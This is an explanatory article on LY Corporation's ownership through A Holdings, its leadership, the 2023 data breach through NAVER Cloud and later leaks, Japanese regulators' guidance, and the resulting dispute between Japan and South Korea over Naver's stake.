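# LY Corporation's leadership, AI strategy and the dispute over its ties with Naver

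## Who runs LY Corporation, and who owns it?

LY Corporation is a Japanese internet company that runs LINE, a messaging app, and Yahoo! JAPAN, a web portal with search, news, mail, shopping and auctions. It also controls PayPay, whose app has about two thirds of Japan's market for payments by barcode or QR code. Revenue for the year to March 2026 was ¥2.04 trillion, and the group had just under 30,000 employees, according to LY Corporation's *有価証券報告書* (2026), its annual securities report.

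Takeshi Idezawa has led LY Corporation since its formation on October 1, 2023. Its majority owner is A Holdings, which SoftBank of Japan and Naver of South Korea own equally. After user data leaked in 2023 through a Naver subsidiary, the Japanese government asked for a review of that ownership.

### From two companies to one

Yahoo Japan, the older half of LY Corporation, started in Tokyo in January 1996 and opened its Japanese-language search service that April. The Korean search company Naver set up Naver Japan in 2007 and bought the Japanese portal livedoor in 2010. Naver Japan launched LINE in 2011. Naver merged its Japanese companies in 2012 and renamed the combined company LINE Corporation in 2013.

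People have long argued over whether that makes LINE Korean or Japanese. In a January 2013 blog post, the newspaper Nihon Keizai Shimbun acknowledged that the company was a subsidiary of a Korean one, but called the app a "purely domestic product" because a team in Japan had planned and built it. The Asia Business Daily's *SoftBank with 50% Stake* quotes the post.

The two businesses combined in several steps. Under SoftBank's (2019) plan, SoftBank and Naver would first buy out LINE's public shareholders, splitting the purchase equally. LINE Corporation would then take over SoftBank's shares in Z Holdings, the parent of Yahoo Japan, and SoftBank and Naver would adjust their stakes in LINE Corporation to 50:50. Finally, LINE Corporation would move its whole business, including the app, into a new subsidiary and transfer that subsidiary to Z Holdings in return for more of its shares.

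The companies planned to complete the deal in October 2020 but did so in March 2021. LINE Corporation, by then a shell company with two equal owners and a majority stake in Z Holdings, took the name A Holdings. LY's majority owner is therefore legally the old LINE Corporation, and LY is the same legal entity as the Yahoo Japan founded in 1996.

LINE and Yahoo Japan remained separate companies under Z Holdings for another two and a half years. Growth in advertising and online shopping slowed, and management concluded that a single company would make decisions faster. On October 1, 2023, Z Holdings absorbed Yahoo Japan and two smaller subsidiaries, took over LINE's Japanese business and changed its name to LY Corporation.

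### The chain of ownership

A Holdings had 62.4% of the votes in LY on March 31, 2026, according to LY Corporation's *Matters Concerning Controlling Shareholder, Etc* (2026). Investors on the Tokyo Stock Exchange hold the rest. SoftBank Corp., the telecoms operator, has 50% of the votes in A Holdings, and Naver and its wholly owned subsidiary NAVER J.Hub have the other 50%. SoftBank Corp. sits below SoftBank Group Japan, which sits below SoftBank Group, Masayoshi Son's investment company.

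Naver's indirect economic interest in LY is its share of A Holdings multiplied by A Holdings' share of LY:

0.50 × 62.4% = 31.2%

SoftBank holds an identical interest through A Holdings. Naver's half of A Holdings accounts for about ¥15.7 billion of the ¥50.2 billion dividend that LY declared in May 2026.

Older figures for A Holdings' share, such as 62.3% and 64.5%, still circulate. The Asia Business Daily gave the 64.5% figure alongside a filing for the year to March 2023. The percentage changes partly because LY keeps buying back its own shares. In May 2025 A Holdings held 62.45% and agreed to sell some of its shares in one such buyback, according to SoftBank's *Notice Concerning Acquisition of Own Shares and Commencement of Tender Offer* (2025). It sold about 176 million shares for ¥93.7 billion. LY cancelled most of the shares it bought, then bought and cancelled another 63 million on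 the market. Because LY's total number of shares also fell, A Holdings ended the fiscal year with almost the same percentage as it had at the start.

SoftBank and Naver own equal stakes in A Holdings, but SoftBank has more control. Under their joint venture agreement of December 2019, SoftBank appoints three of the company's five directors and Naver appoints two. Naver also agreed that SoftBank would consolidate A Holdings, counting it as a subsidiary and including its sales and profits in SoftBank's accounts, for as long as SoftBank has at least 50% of the votes. Naver's founder, Hae Jin Lee, became chairperson. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver-SoftBank Joint Venture Named 'A Holdings' Confirmed* lists the first board: Lee and LINE's finance chief, In Joon Hwang, from Naver's side, two SoftBank executives, and Mitsunobu Koshiba, the chairman of JSR Corporation.

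This is why SoftBank says it already controls a company of which it owns exactly half. A Naver official told The Asia Business Daily that Naver had agreed to the arrangement at the time of the merger, and that taking LINE out of its accounts had raised the operating profit of its remaining business. Hwang Yong-sik, a professor of business administration at Sejong University in Seoul, was more critical in the same article. He said SoftBank should have represented both partners when problems arose, and that its formal status as parent made it easier to press for more Japanese influence over LINE.

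Naver kept a veto over some major decisions. Under the 2019 agreement, A Holdings needs both partners' written consent to approve a significant change to LY's articles of incorporation, a share issue that would cut A Holdings' stake to 50% or less, or the disposal of more than a fifth of LY's assets. Neither partner may transfer its A Holdings shares without the other's consent.

Because SoftBank and Naver each own half of A Holdings, a very small transfer would give one of them formal control. In May 2024, during talks on Naver's stake, SoftBank's chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, said that SoftBank was considering buying anywhere from 1% to 100% of it, The Asia Business Daily reported. If SoftBank bought 1% of Naver's stake, it would own 50.5% of A Holdings and Naver 49.5%, while Naver's economic interest in LY would fall only from 31.2% to 30.9%. SoftBank could then win ordinary shareholder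 votes, including the election of directors, without relying on a contract. It would still lack the two-thirds majority that Japanese company law requires for steps such as changing a company's articles, and Naver would keep its contractual vetoes until the partners rewrote them.

A second contract governs what A Holdings may do at LY. It originally let A Holdings name six of LY's inside directors, three for each partner, but an amendment in May 2025 changed the number to between two and four. LY considers A Holdings' influence on its governance limited because most of its board members are independent outside directors, and a committee of them examines large transactions with SoftBank and Naver companies. After LY made that assessment, however, Idezawa joined SoftBank's board on June 23, 2026, to create "business synergies", in LY's words. Three months earlier, no LY director held a post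 at a parent company.

Nvidia, the American chipmaker, will invest $1 billion for about 4.54% of Naver and overtake Lee as its third-largest shareholder, according to Tsai (2026), in *Nvidia to become Naver’s third-largest shareholder*. This will give Nvidia an indirect stake of roughly 1.4% in LY through Naver's half of A Holdings. The investment doesn't change the 50-50 ownership of A Holdings.

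### Takeshi Idezawa

Idezawa came to LINE by way of livedoor, an internet firm he joined in 2002, when it was called Livin' on the Edge. He had previously studied at Waseda University and worked in sales at a life insurer. At livedoor he ran a new mobile content unit, separate from the main portal business. He became chief executive in April 2007, after the authorities arrested several livedoor executives. According to LY, the company returned to full-year profit within a year and a half.

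Naver's purchase of livedoor brought Idezawa into the group that made LINE. According to LY Corporation's *Takeshi Idezawa* (2026), he became a director of NHN Japan, the merged Japanese company, in January 2012, chief operating officer of LINE in April 2014, and chief executive a year later. After the 2021 combination, he was co-chief executive of Z Holdings with Kentaro Kawabe, who came from Yahoo Japan. He has been sole chief executive since April 2023, six months before the company became LY.

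In *Strategic Growth in the AI Era*, a July 2025 interview on LY Corporation's blog, Idezawa describes his role as a "catalyst". He says he is not the type to lead by force. He listens, tries to learn what each person is good at, puts people in the right posts and lets the teams react with one another. He thinks this suits LY because its managers have such different backgrounds. Some set out to found startups, while others arrived through acquisitions or from abroad. He also believes change tends to start at the edges of an organisation, as it did with his mobile unit at livedoor.

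He credits Lee and Jungho Shin, both from Naver's side, with teaching him to put the product first at a time when Japanese internet companies mostly thought about the business first. Shin is now LY's product chief. When he himself became chief executive of livedoor, he began to work backward from an imagined future, an approach called "future-back" in the interview. He thinks no other leader does this as thoroughly as Son, whom he came to work with through the combination with Yahoo Japan.

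Company blogs rarely press their own chief executives hard, but the interview did ask Idezawa about LY's move from fully remote to hybrid work, which employees had criticised. He answered that generative AI had changed the pace at which the company must work, that new ideas need unplanned conversation in person, and that a flexible workplace is worth little if the company stagnates. He may well listen to employees, but he overruled many of them on this. "Catalyst" seems to describe how he staffs and connects teams better than how he makes hard decisions.

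Asked about his most difficult period, he chose a data problem that surfaced just after the March 2021 combination, rather than livedoor or the 2023 leak. Engineers at a Chinese affiliate had been able to see LINE users' personal information.

### The board and the other leaders

LY began with Idezawa, Kawabe and Shin as representative directors, which gave each of them the legal power to act for the company. Idezawa is the only one of the three still in that role.

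Shin was the first to go, leaving the board at the June 2024 shareholders' meeting, during the dispute over Naver's stake. The board went from four inside directors to two and from three outside directors to four, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SoftBank "No Agreement Reached on Capital Relationship with Naver... Discussions Will Continue"*, which pointed out that every remaining director was Japanese. LY said it wanted to separate oversight from day-to-day management. Shin had joined Naver Japan in 2008 as head of corporate planning and become LINE's chief operating officer in 2014, according to LY Corporation's *Jungho Shin* (2026). The Korean press calls Shin the "Father of Line", and Idezawa also credits "Shin and the team" with creating the app.

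Management changed less than the board. Naver's side lost its seat on LY's board but kept a large say in what LY builds. Shin stayed on as chief product officer and still held the post in April 2026, when LY Corporation also listed Hwang, one of Naver's first two nominees to the board of A Holdings, as head of global investment.

Kawabe left two years after Shin. He had joined Yahoo Japan in 2000, when it took over the mobile internet startup he ran. He became Yahoo Japan's chief executive in 2018 and chairman of Z Holdings in April 2023. He told LY he would retire as a director when his term ended, and LY Corporation's *臨時報告書* (2026), a notice of April 6, gave the date as June 19, 2026. LY Corporation mentioned only his wish to retire, but the technology site mashdigi reported that he was leaving to pursue an AI startup.

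After the June 2026 meeting, the board still had two inside directors and four outside ones. Ryosuke Sakaue, the finance chief, became the second inside director (LY Corporation, *Ryosuke Sakaue*, 2026). Genichi Tamatsuka, the president of Lotte Holdings, and Aki Shimizu, a lawyer and former judge, replaced two outside directors.

LY's newest senior post is chief operating officer, which it created for Makoto Hide on October 1, 2026. Hide had run the commerce business since LY's first day, according to the list of officers in LY Corporation (2023). The company said it wanted to support growth and speed up execution across the organisation, Telecompaper's *LY Corporation appoints Hide to newly created COO role* reports. Hide does not sit on the board.

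### The regulators and their terms

Two Japanese authorities dealt with the 2023 leak. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC, or "the ministry") regulates telecommunications, including messaging services such as LINE. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC, or "the privacy commission") oversees how companies handle personal data.

The ministry mainly used administrative guidance, a non-binding written request by a Japanese agency for a company to act in a certain way. Its main concern was the secrecy of communications, which under Article 4 of the Telecommunications Business Act covers users' communications and data about them. The ministry gave LY such guidance in fiscal 2023 and again in fiscal 2024, and the privacy commission also issued LY a recommendation.

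## What leaked in 2023, and what did Japan's regulators ask LY to change?

The ministry had warned both LINE and Yahoo Japan about their handling of user data before the 2023 breach came to light. It warned LINE in 2021 about access by a contractor, and Yahoo Japan in August 2023 about data the company gave to Naver.

### The earlier warnings

Idezawa said his most difficult period was the data problem that became public on March 17, 2021. LINE China, an affiliate in Dalian, had access to servers in Japan. It maintained the tool that LINE used to review messages and posts that other users had reported. Its staff also had access to a system for employees who dealt with criminal investigators. Four engineers opened users' information 35 times in all, according to Matsuzawa's study for the NLI Research Institute in Tokyo, *LINEヤフーの個人情報流出事案* (松澤, 2024).

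The Japan Times (2021) reported that LINE also kept users' photos and videos on a server in South Korea, though it stored the text of their chats in Japan. LINE had about 86 million users in Japan at the time, and public bodies used it too.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found no leak and no violation of the secrecy of communications, but it relied on LINE's own report. According to its written guidance of April 26, *LINE 株式会社に対する指導* (2021), LINE could not show that it had granted every access right properly, and its checks on who was logging in were not strict enough. The ministry told LINE to review access rights, strengthen logins and monitoring, and assess the risks of letting contractors handle data.

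While developing its search engine technology, Yahoo Japan itself gave Naver search data on a trial basis from May 18 to July 26, 2023. The data came from about 7.56 million browsers and included location data for about 4.10 million of them, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Administrative guidance to Yahoo Japan Corporation* (2023). The number of people was probably lower, since one person may use several browsers. The ministry concluded that Yahoo Japan had not adequately notified users or protected the location data. It issued the guidance on August 30, when attackers already controlled a computer at one of LINE's contractors.

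### How the attackers got in

The contractor was a South Korean company that did security maintenance for both LINE and NAVER Cloud, the Naver subsidiary that ran much of LINE's IT infrastructure. On August 10 and 24, 2023, malware infected a computer at the company and let the attackers control it remotely, Matsuzawa writes. On September 14 the company connected to NAVER Cloud's data centre for a routine inspection, and the attackers used the connection to infect machines there. Between September 18 and 26 they gained administrator rights at NAVER Cloud and stole LINE employees' IDs and passwords.

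The attackers broke into LINE through its contractor NAVER Cloud. They could do this because the two companies shared an authentication system, which checks employees' identities and decides what they may log in to, and because the network link between them allowed broad access. The attackers entered LINE's systems on October 9, eight days after LINE became part of LY Corporation, and logged in as LINE employees.

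LY's security team noticed suspicious activity on October 17. Ten days later LY concluded that an outsider had probably broken in, and it reset passwords and began to cut off access from NAVER Cloud. It told users and the public on November 27, according to LY Corporation's *Notice and apology regarding information leakage due to unauthorized access* (2023). LY first dated the earliest unauthorised access to October 9, but in December it corrected this to September 14. That was 33 days before LY noticed the activity, and users were told 41 days after LY noticed.

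NAVER Cloud didn't notice at all until LY pointed out the intrusion.

### What leaked

LY gave its final count on February 14, 2024. It covers data that leaked and data that may have leaked.

| Whose data | Records | Of which estimates |
|---|---|---|
| LINE users | 302,980 | 49,751 |
| Business partners | 86,211 | 89 |
| Employees and other staff | 130,315 | 70,671 |
| Total | 519,506 | 120,511 |

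Nearly a quarter of the total is therefore an estimate. The total had also grown by about 79,000 that day, almost entirely because LY had finished checking the services its staff used for internal communication, such as email and Slack. The staff records include 20,938 from Naver's group of companies, so the breach, which reached LINE through Naver, also harmed Naver itself.

The total is the number of records and accounts, and some people appear more than once. MLex's *LINE data breach sees Japan's LY Corp hit with PPC corrective recommendation* (2024) gives the figure as "nearly 520,000 individuals", which is probably too high.

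About 130,000 of the user records belonged to people in Japan. Much of the user data recorded what people had done on LINE, such as reacting to messages or buying stickers. LY said the attackers did not get chat messages, bank details or credit card numbers.

The ministry used a much smaller figure, "20,000 or more", because it counted only information protected by the secrecy of communications. LY counted 22,239 such records, 8,982 of them from users in Japan. These records concern interactions between particular users and make up about 7% of LY's total of 302,980 user records. They mattered most to the ministry because the law protects such data even when nobody has read a message.

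### The ministry's findings

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications set out its findings in its guidance to LY Corporation on March 5, 2024. The ministry's English summary, *Measures (Guidance) for Ensuring Protection of secrecy of communications and Cyber Security* (2024), describes the infected maintenance company only as NAVER Cloud's subcontractor. According to the full Japanese text, NAVER Cloud and LY had each hired the company, so LY was responsible for supervising it directly as well as for supervising NAVER Cloud.

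Most of the ministry's findings stemmed from LY's dependence on Naver. LINE had started using NAVER Cloud's platform when Naver owned LINE outright, and it kept doing so after that ownership ended. NAVER Cloud still stored LINE employees' IDs and passwords, and LINE's personnel system copied account details to servers at both companies. LY also gave NAVER Cloud broad access to the old LINE network because it paid NAVER Cloud to build and run servers there.

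LY therefore needed strong defences of its own, but the ministry found them weak. LY blocked only a few kinds of traffic from NAVER Cloud and lacked good tools for detecting intruders. Many important systems required only an ID and a password, although in 2021 the ministry had told LINE to strengthen its logins.

The lack of two-factor authentication on some systems probably did the most damage. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a registered phone, in addition to a password. In its April 1 reply, *3月5日付総務省からの行政指導に対する報告書（概要）* (2024), LY Corporation reported that the attackers had not harmed the servers and systems that used it.

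The ministry also criticized LY's supervision of its contractors. LY's contracts did not provide for regular assessments or require contractors to meet particular security standards, and LY had not regularly checked NAVER Cloud's precautions. The ministry thought this was partly because Naver was also an indirect owner of LY, and it also asked for a review of those capital ties.

LY's dependence on Naver then slowed the investigation. The ministry asked LY for information several times, but LY missed deadlines or gave unclear answers because it had not finished its inquiries. The ministry inferred that Naver held many of the logs showing who had logged in and what they had done. The attack had also come through NAVER Cloud, the contractor LY relied on for the first level of LINE's security monitoring. In March 2024 the ministry still could not establish the exact route of the attack.

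It asked LY to separate its network and authentication system from NAVER Cloud's, collect its own logs, monitor its systems from Japan and supervise its contractors properly. LY had to report every three months for at least a year.

### The privacy commission's recommendation

The privacy commission issued a recommendation to LY on March 28, 2024, for failing to organise the protection of personal data as the law requires. It agreed with the ministry on most of the technical failings and said more than the ministry about why LY had tolerated them. Its findings on this appear in LY Corporation's *Report Submitted on September 30, 2024, in Response to Request for Report* (2024).

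LY had not supervised NAVER Cloud as a handler of personal data because it did not consider NAVER Cloud to be one. The contract was for servers and software, and LY had never asked NAVER Cloud to process the user data that leaked. That distinction was reasonable on paper, but the commission judged LY by the access it had allowed. NAVER Cloud could reach the systems that held the data, and so could anyone who broke into NAVER Cloud.

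LINE had made a similar mistake after the commission issued it guidance in 2021. It decided to require two-factor authentication for access to its most critical personal data, but left out the data analysis system that the attackers later entered, because it considered the information there less sensitive. The commission disagreed. A record of how someone uses LINE's services can reveal where they go, what they can afford and what they like.

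The commission also criticised LY for taking about three and a half months to grasp the full scope of the breach. The investigation took that long because LY had to rely on Naver and NAVER Cloud.

The commission believed that LY could have prevented or detected the intrusion by allowing only necessary traffic from NAVER Cloud. Two-factor authentication had protected the systems that used it. LY could have introduced both measures while remaining NAVER Cloud's customer. The better argument for separating from Naver's systems is that LY could not inspect the systems NAVER Cloud ran, or investigate them quickly when something went wrong. The ministry considered technical fixes insufficient without a change in who controlled and supervised the systems.

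### Separating LY from Naver

In its first timetable, in April 2024, LY planned to separate its own employee systems by March 2025, those of its Japanese subsidiaries by March 2026 and those of its overseas subsidiaries by December 2026. In a second letter to LY, on April 16, the ministry objected that complete separation was more than two years away and asked LY to move faster. LY then brought the overseas deadline forward by nine months, to March 2026, in its report of June 28, according to LY Corporation (2024).

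It met the new date. The main steps appear in LY Corporation's *Measures to Prevent Recurrence in Accordance with MIC's Administrative Guidance* (2026):

- In March 2024, LY set up firewalls against unnecessary traffic from NAVER Cloud.
- By the end of October 2024, it had moved the first level of security monitoring to Japan and applied two-factor authentication to all internal systems that its employees used.
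- By the end of March 2025, it had separated its own systems from Naver's, apart from some that held accounting and tax data. Those followed in June.
- By the end of March 2026, its subsidiaries in Japan and abroad had separated their systems too.
- By the end of June 2026, it had deleted the data that remained on the old systems for audits and backups.

LY also inspected NAVER Cloud on site, signed an agreement that lets it audit the company, and ended its contract with the infected maintenance company. Contractors who connect to LY's network must now use computers that LY lends them, unless LY's head of information security grants an exception.

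Most of the evidence for these repairs comes from LY, though some outside testing supports it. In 2024 LY hired ethical hackers to attack its systems with methods from the 2023 breach and others common in the industry. Its defences missed some of the simulated attacks, and in February 2025 LY finished adding the detection rules it had planned in response. These misses make the test more reassuring than a clean result would have been, but they also mean that LY's defences still had gaps several months after the first repairs.

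Ending contracts with Naver took longer than blocking network traffic. LY decided to end both Naver's work on LY's services in Japan and its own use of Naver technology to run its business, according to LY Corporation's *Future Policies and Plans Regarding the Outsourcing Relationship with NAVER Corporation* (2024). LY stopped outsourcing work on those services to Naver's smaller group companies in March 2025 and to Naver and NAVER Cloud in December 2025, according to its *Information and Progress on Measures to Prevent Recurrence* (2026). In March 2026, it stopped using Naver's technology to run its business, which also affected its AI work.

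LY and its subsidiaries may still use products that Naver sells to the general public, including general-purpose APIs, which let one company's software use another's. They may also give Naver work for their overseas businesses and work with companies that are both LY affiliates and Naver subsidiaries. LY made a further exception for some existing partners that joined the Naver group after forming an alliance with LY.

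NAVER Cloud no longer runs LY's employee logins or the systems LY's staff depend on. LY still has some dealings with Naver, and it assessed the risks of those itself.

On July 15, 2026, LY Corporation submitted its final reports to the ministry and the privacy commission. It announced that both had received them, which does not mean either had approved the work. The ministry made new criticisms of LY sixteen days later.

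### Two leaks that had nothing to do with NAVER Cloud

LY itself caused the first of these incidents. On November 28, 2024, during the separation work, the photo-sharing feature LINE Album began showing some users parts of other people's pictures. LY had switched to its own new system for making thumbnails, the small previews of photos. While processing one image, the system sometimes mixed in part of the next image in the queue.

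The ministry blamed the error on developers' poor understanding of the program and inadequate testing before the launch. In its guidance to LY Corporation on March 28, 2025, it used LY's estimate that images from about 70,000 users in Japan, and 135,000 in total, had appeared in other people's thumbnails. As in 2023, it found that communications protected by secrecy rules had leaked. The album error probably exposed the protected communications of more people than the 2023 attack did, though the comparison is rough because the 2023 figure of 22,239 counts records rather than users.

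No firewall between LY and Naver would have prevented this. Separating from Naver may make such errors more likely if LY has to build more of its own software, though the ministry did not link the new image system to the separation.

The LINE Games leak is harder for LY to explain, because the company had just spent two years improving its supervision of other companies. From May 25, 2022, to April 3, 2026, Treenod, a partner that develops and runs games for LINE, sent user identifiers to an outside analytics company to study advertising. It did not have LY's approval and did not tell users. The leak began before the NAVER Cloud breach and continued through almost all of the repairs that followed.

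The ministry counted about 8.03 million leaked items, 7.52 million of them from users in Japan, in its guidance to LY Corporation on July 31, 2026. Two weeks earlier, LY had announced a leak of about 7.1 million identifier records from 6.1 million users, according to MLex's *Japan's LY Corp discloses external transmission of LINE GAME user identifiers* (2026). The ministry's count may be higher because it included other kinds of identifier as well as LINE's internal ones. The identifiers don't name anyone, but combining them with other data might reveal who a user was. LY reported no misuse.

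LY and the ministry also explained the leak differently. LY told the public that nobody had checked the settings of an advertising tool carefully enough. The ministry, drawing on LY's report to it, said Treenod had not realised that the identifiers were personal data and believed it could use them without asking. It added that LY had reviewed the games whenever Treenod updated them, but had not examined in detail the part of the software that collected the data. The ministry blamed LY for weak supervision and weak reviews.

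The Treenod leak resembles the NAVER Cloud case, despite the different technology. LY had not formally entrusted Treenod with managing user data, just as it had not entrusted NAVER Cloud with the data that leaked in 2023, but both companies could access the data. The Treenod leak continued for 21 months after LY's new rules for contractors took effect in July 2024.

In *Measures (Guidance) for Ensuring Protection of Specified User Information* (2026), the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found that LY had broken a rule requiring companies to let users check what data an app sends elsewhere, to whom and why. It also found that LY had acted against the intent of a rule on the proper handling of user data by large telecom services. This time, the ministry did not treat the leak as a violation of the secrecy of communications. It told LY to check every LINE-related app for similar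 transmissions and to report every three months for another year.

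## Why did Naver's stake become a dispute between Japan and South Korea, and what came of it?

Most of the ministry's March 2024 guidance dealt with networks, logins and contractors, but ministers in both countries ended up arguing about a short request near the end concerning ownership. The request put pressure on a South Korean company over control of Japan's most popular messaging app.

### The ministry's argument

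The ministry started from LY's duty to supervise its contractors. As NAVER Cloud's customer, LY should have been able to set security conditions, check that they were met and insist on fixes. But Naver, which owned NAVER Cloud, also owned half of LY's parent. In its guidance to LY on March 5, 2024, the ministry concluded that this ownership had made it hard for LY to demand proper security from Naver.

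The ministry did not blame ownership alone. It treated LY's technical reliance on Naver and Naver's shareholding as a single relationship of control.

LY had already promised to restrict Naver's access and separate the two companies' logins. The ministry thought this would not be enough. Several important systems would take a long time to separate, and LY still planned to leave some development and maintenance with Naver afterwards. LY had also not made clear whether it would reconsider Naver's work on the live systems that serve LINE's users. None of these objections would apply if LY stopped using Naver as a contractor.

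The ministry asked LY to raise the matter with its owners, A Holdings, Naver and SoftBank, and have them consider changes to LY's management structure, "including a review of the relationship of substantial capital control by a contractor". It addressed the request to LY alone, set no target for Naver's stake and did not mention a sale.

LY told the ministry on April 1 that it had asked its owners to review the capital ties, so that ownership would not affect how it supervised Naver. In its second guidance to LY, on April 16, the ministry objected that LY had reported little more than making this request. It now wanted the whole group, including its parent companies, to consider the capital ties urgently, and it wanted LY to report the results by July 1. LY also had to specify which of its contracts with Naver it would end, reduce or keep, and when.

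The April guidance set a deadline for the owners to reach a view on the capital ties, but it contained no instruction for Naver to sell its stake.

### From "review" to "sell"

Much of the press left out that distinction. A Reuters story published by Arab News, *South Korea's Naver says undecided about future of Japanese LY Corp stake* (2024), described the guidance as a call for a "selldown" of Naver's holding. KED Global's *Naver to submit remedies to Japan without A Holdings stake sale* (2024) said the guidance suggested that Naver divest its stake.

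Takeaki Matsumoto, Japan's communications minister, rejected this reading on May 10. He told reporters that the guidance "was not done from the perspective of management rights", according to *Not a Matter of Management Rights* in Asia Economy, the Korean newspaper behind The Asia Business Daily. Yoshimasa Hayashi, the government's chief spokesman, had said that Japan still welcomed foreign investment, including from South Korea.

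The denial fits the wording of the guidance. Naver and SoftBank could have changed the capital ties without trading shares, for example by rewriting their agreement on who appoints directors. But a sale was the obvious way to reduce an owner's influence, and SoftBank, the obvious buyer, would have gained a majority with even a tiny purchase.

As Asia Economy pointed out, Matsumoto did not explain how a review of capital control could be unrelated to management rights. That criticism seems fair, because even though the ministry may well have cared only about security, it asked for a change that would probably have given SoftBank control. Members of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party made the denial harder to believe by arguing that platforms such as LINE were public goods and urging LY to end its dependence on Naver.

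### How well does the argument hold up?

The conflict of roles was real, but the ministry had little evidence that it caused the security failures. The ministry wrote only that ownership had probably contributed, and gave no example of Naver using its ownership to refuse a security request from LY. By the ministry's account, LY had made hardly any such requests, since it had never regularly checked NAVER Cloud's precautions.

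There are simpler explanations for that. The privacy commission found that LY did not consider NAVER Cloud a handler of personal data. LY also had a more powerful owner, SoftBank, that could have backed it against Naver. The ministry could still be right, because a company may not bother to ask when it expects its owner to say no, but ownership is one plausible cause among several.

Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, called the request "very unusual". Her view has some support in LY's history. After the 2021 problem at LINE's Chinese affiliate and again after the Treenod leak, the ministry asked for better controls and supervision, although Naver owned half of A Holdings both times.

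The ministry's request was unusual, but neither case settles whether it treated Naver more harshly because it was Korean. The 2021 contractor was LINE's own affiliate, and Treenod has no stake in A Holdings, so both cases lacked the conflict that worried the ministry in 2024. A fair comparison would be a Japanese company that leaked data through a contractor that owned half of its parent, but few companies have an ownership structure like LY's.

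It is unclear whether a change of ownership was necessary, since Naver's half ownership of A Holdings did not stop LY from imposing security demands on NAVER Cloud. LY inspected NAVER Cloud on site and demanded corrections in February 2024, before the ministry's first guidance. Further audits followed in April and June, and LY confirmed that NAVER Cloud had made the corrections, according to LY Corporation's *3月5日付及び4月16日付総務省からの行政指導に対する7月1日提出報告書（概要）* (2024). LY had the government and the public behind it by then, and might have found this harder in an ordinary year.

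The April audit was for contractors covered by Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act. The government had designated LY Corporation as an important infrastructure operator under that law on November 16, 2023, eleven days before LY disclosed the breach. The designation requires LY to submit important new equipment for screening in advance. Japan could therefore examine LY's suppliers regardless of who owned its shares.

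A small sale would not have solved the problem either, because Naver would have kept nearly all of its financial interest in LY. To remove the conflict, Naver would have had to sell most of its stake, or LY would have had to stop hiring Naver.

LY stopped hiring Naver for nearly all of its work in Japan. This answered the ministry's objections to the long separation timeline and continued outsourcing without any A Holdings shares changing hands. Some conflict remains, because Naver may still do work for LY's overseas businesses. But the case for changing the ownership is much weaker now than in March 2024, when Naver still ran LINE's systems.

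LY itself did not consider foreign ownership dangerous in general. On March 12, 2024, a week after the first guidance, LY appeared before a ministry working group on economic security that was considering limits on foreign investment in telecoms. It supported a limit for NTT, the former state monopoly, because NTT owns cable routes and other facilities that no competitor has. It opposed excessive limits for other companies, arguing in *経済安全保障WG（第2回）事業者ヒアリングご説明資料* (2024) that platforms compete across borders and that foreign companies already dominate the global market.

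It also opposed new nationality rules for directors, which it thought would make boards less diverse. LY had one foreign director out of seven at the time and none three months later.

LY could, without contradicting itself, oppose general limits on foreign investors and want Naver, its main contractor, to have less power as an owner. The submission suggests that LY was concerned about Naver being both a contractor and an owner, rather than about its nationality.

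### The reaction in South Korea

The South Korean government at first left the decision to Naver. Lee Jong-ho, the science and ICT minister, said on May 8 that his ministry had been in touch with Naver since late 2023 and respected its business decisions. His priority was to keep Korean companies from being disadvantaged abroad, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to ensure Naver continues to operate popular instant messaging app*. Critics in South Korea thought the government was doing too little.

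The presidential office took a firmer line the following week, promising Naver support on May 13 and warning Japan against treating the company unfairly. The next day its policy chief, Sung Tae-yoon, offered technical and administrative help if LY sent Japan a security plan that didn't include a change in ownership.

Sung also argued that Japan had repeatedly said it was not ordering a sale, so it should never act against Naver for keeping its stake. Many South Koreans doubted Japan's denials, but Sung treated them as a commitment. KED Global reported that an unnamed official in the presidential office had told The Korea Economic Daily that LY's July report would not include a sale by Naver, and it did not.

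This support also put pressure on Naver, which had seriously considered selling as part of a reorganisation of its overseas business. A senior South Korean official said the government could not help if Naver decided to sell, but would support it if it decided not to. Asia Economy's *Government Urges No Sale of Line... Naver Contemplates Global Business Restructuring* took this as opposition to a sale. The government's position made selling politically awkward for Naver, while Japan was pressing for a change.

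Lee Yong-woo, a politician from the opposition Democratic Party and a former co-chief executive of KakaoBank, warned that if Naver responded passively and its shares lost value, shareholders could sue it for neglecting its duty to them. The Naver labour union wanted above all to protect the LINE group's workers and the technology they had developed, and thought the best way was for Naver not to sell its stake.

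The union had a practical reason to worry, because a sale of Naver's entire stake would have left LINE Plus's Korean employees working for a group controlled by SoftBank alone. LY owns all of LINE Plus, a company in Seongnam, near Seoul, that develops services and runs overseas marketing.

The dispute reached the two countries' leaders on May 26, when President Yoon Suk Yeol met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Seoul. Yoon told Kishida that he did not understand the guidance as a demand for Naver to sell, and that the issue should not damage relations. Kishida described the guidance as a request to review security governance. By accepting Japan's account of its own guidance, Yoon made it harder for Japan to press for a sale later.

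### The talks between Naver and SoftBank

Takeshi Idezawa made LY's request to its owners public on May 8, when LY presented its annual results. According to Asia Economy's *Line Yahoo Sale Could Trigger Major Global Business Shift*, he said that LY was "strongly requesting" a change in the capital relationship and that Masayoshi Son was taking the situation very seriously. Korean newspapers reported this as a request for Naver to sell, although Idezawa's quoted words did not ask for a sale. The Asia Economy article also said that LY wanted SoftBank to gain a majority.

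Choi avoided saying whether Naver would comply. On a May 3 earnings call, she said Naver would treat its stake as a question of medium- and long-term strategy, not of whether to follow the guidance. This kept a sale possible without making it look like obedience to Japan. She also said Naver and LY had no especially close business cooperation, though Naver would lose some revenue when LY stopped using its infrastructure.

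Naver's reticence may also have been a bargaining tactic. Hwang Yong-sik of Sejong University thought Naver was trying to get a higher price and keep its businesses in Southeast Asia.

SoftBank's Junichi Miyakawa was more open about wanting a deal. On May 9, he confirmed that the companies were discussing the shares. He said full ownership would allow various new strategies, but a split of about 51 to 49 would change almost nothing. He also wanted a price low enough not to harm SoftBank's other businesses.

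SoftBank would have found it difficult to buy Naver's whole stake. Asia Economy estimated that the stake was worth more than 8 trillion won, and probably more than 10 trillion with a premium for control. SoftBank had about 17 trillion won in cash, and the purchase would have used more than half of that.

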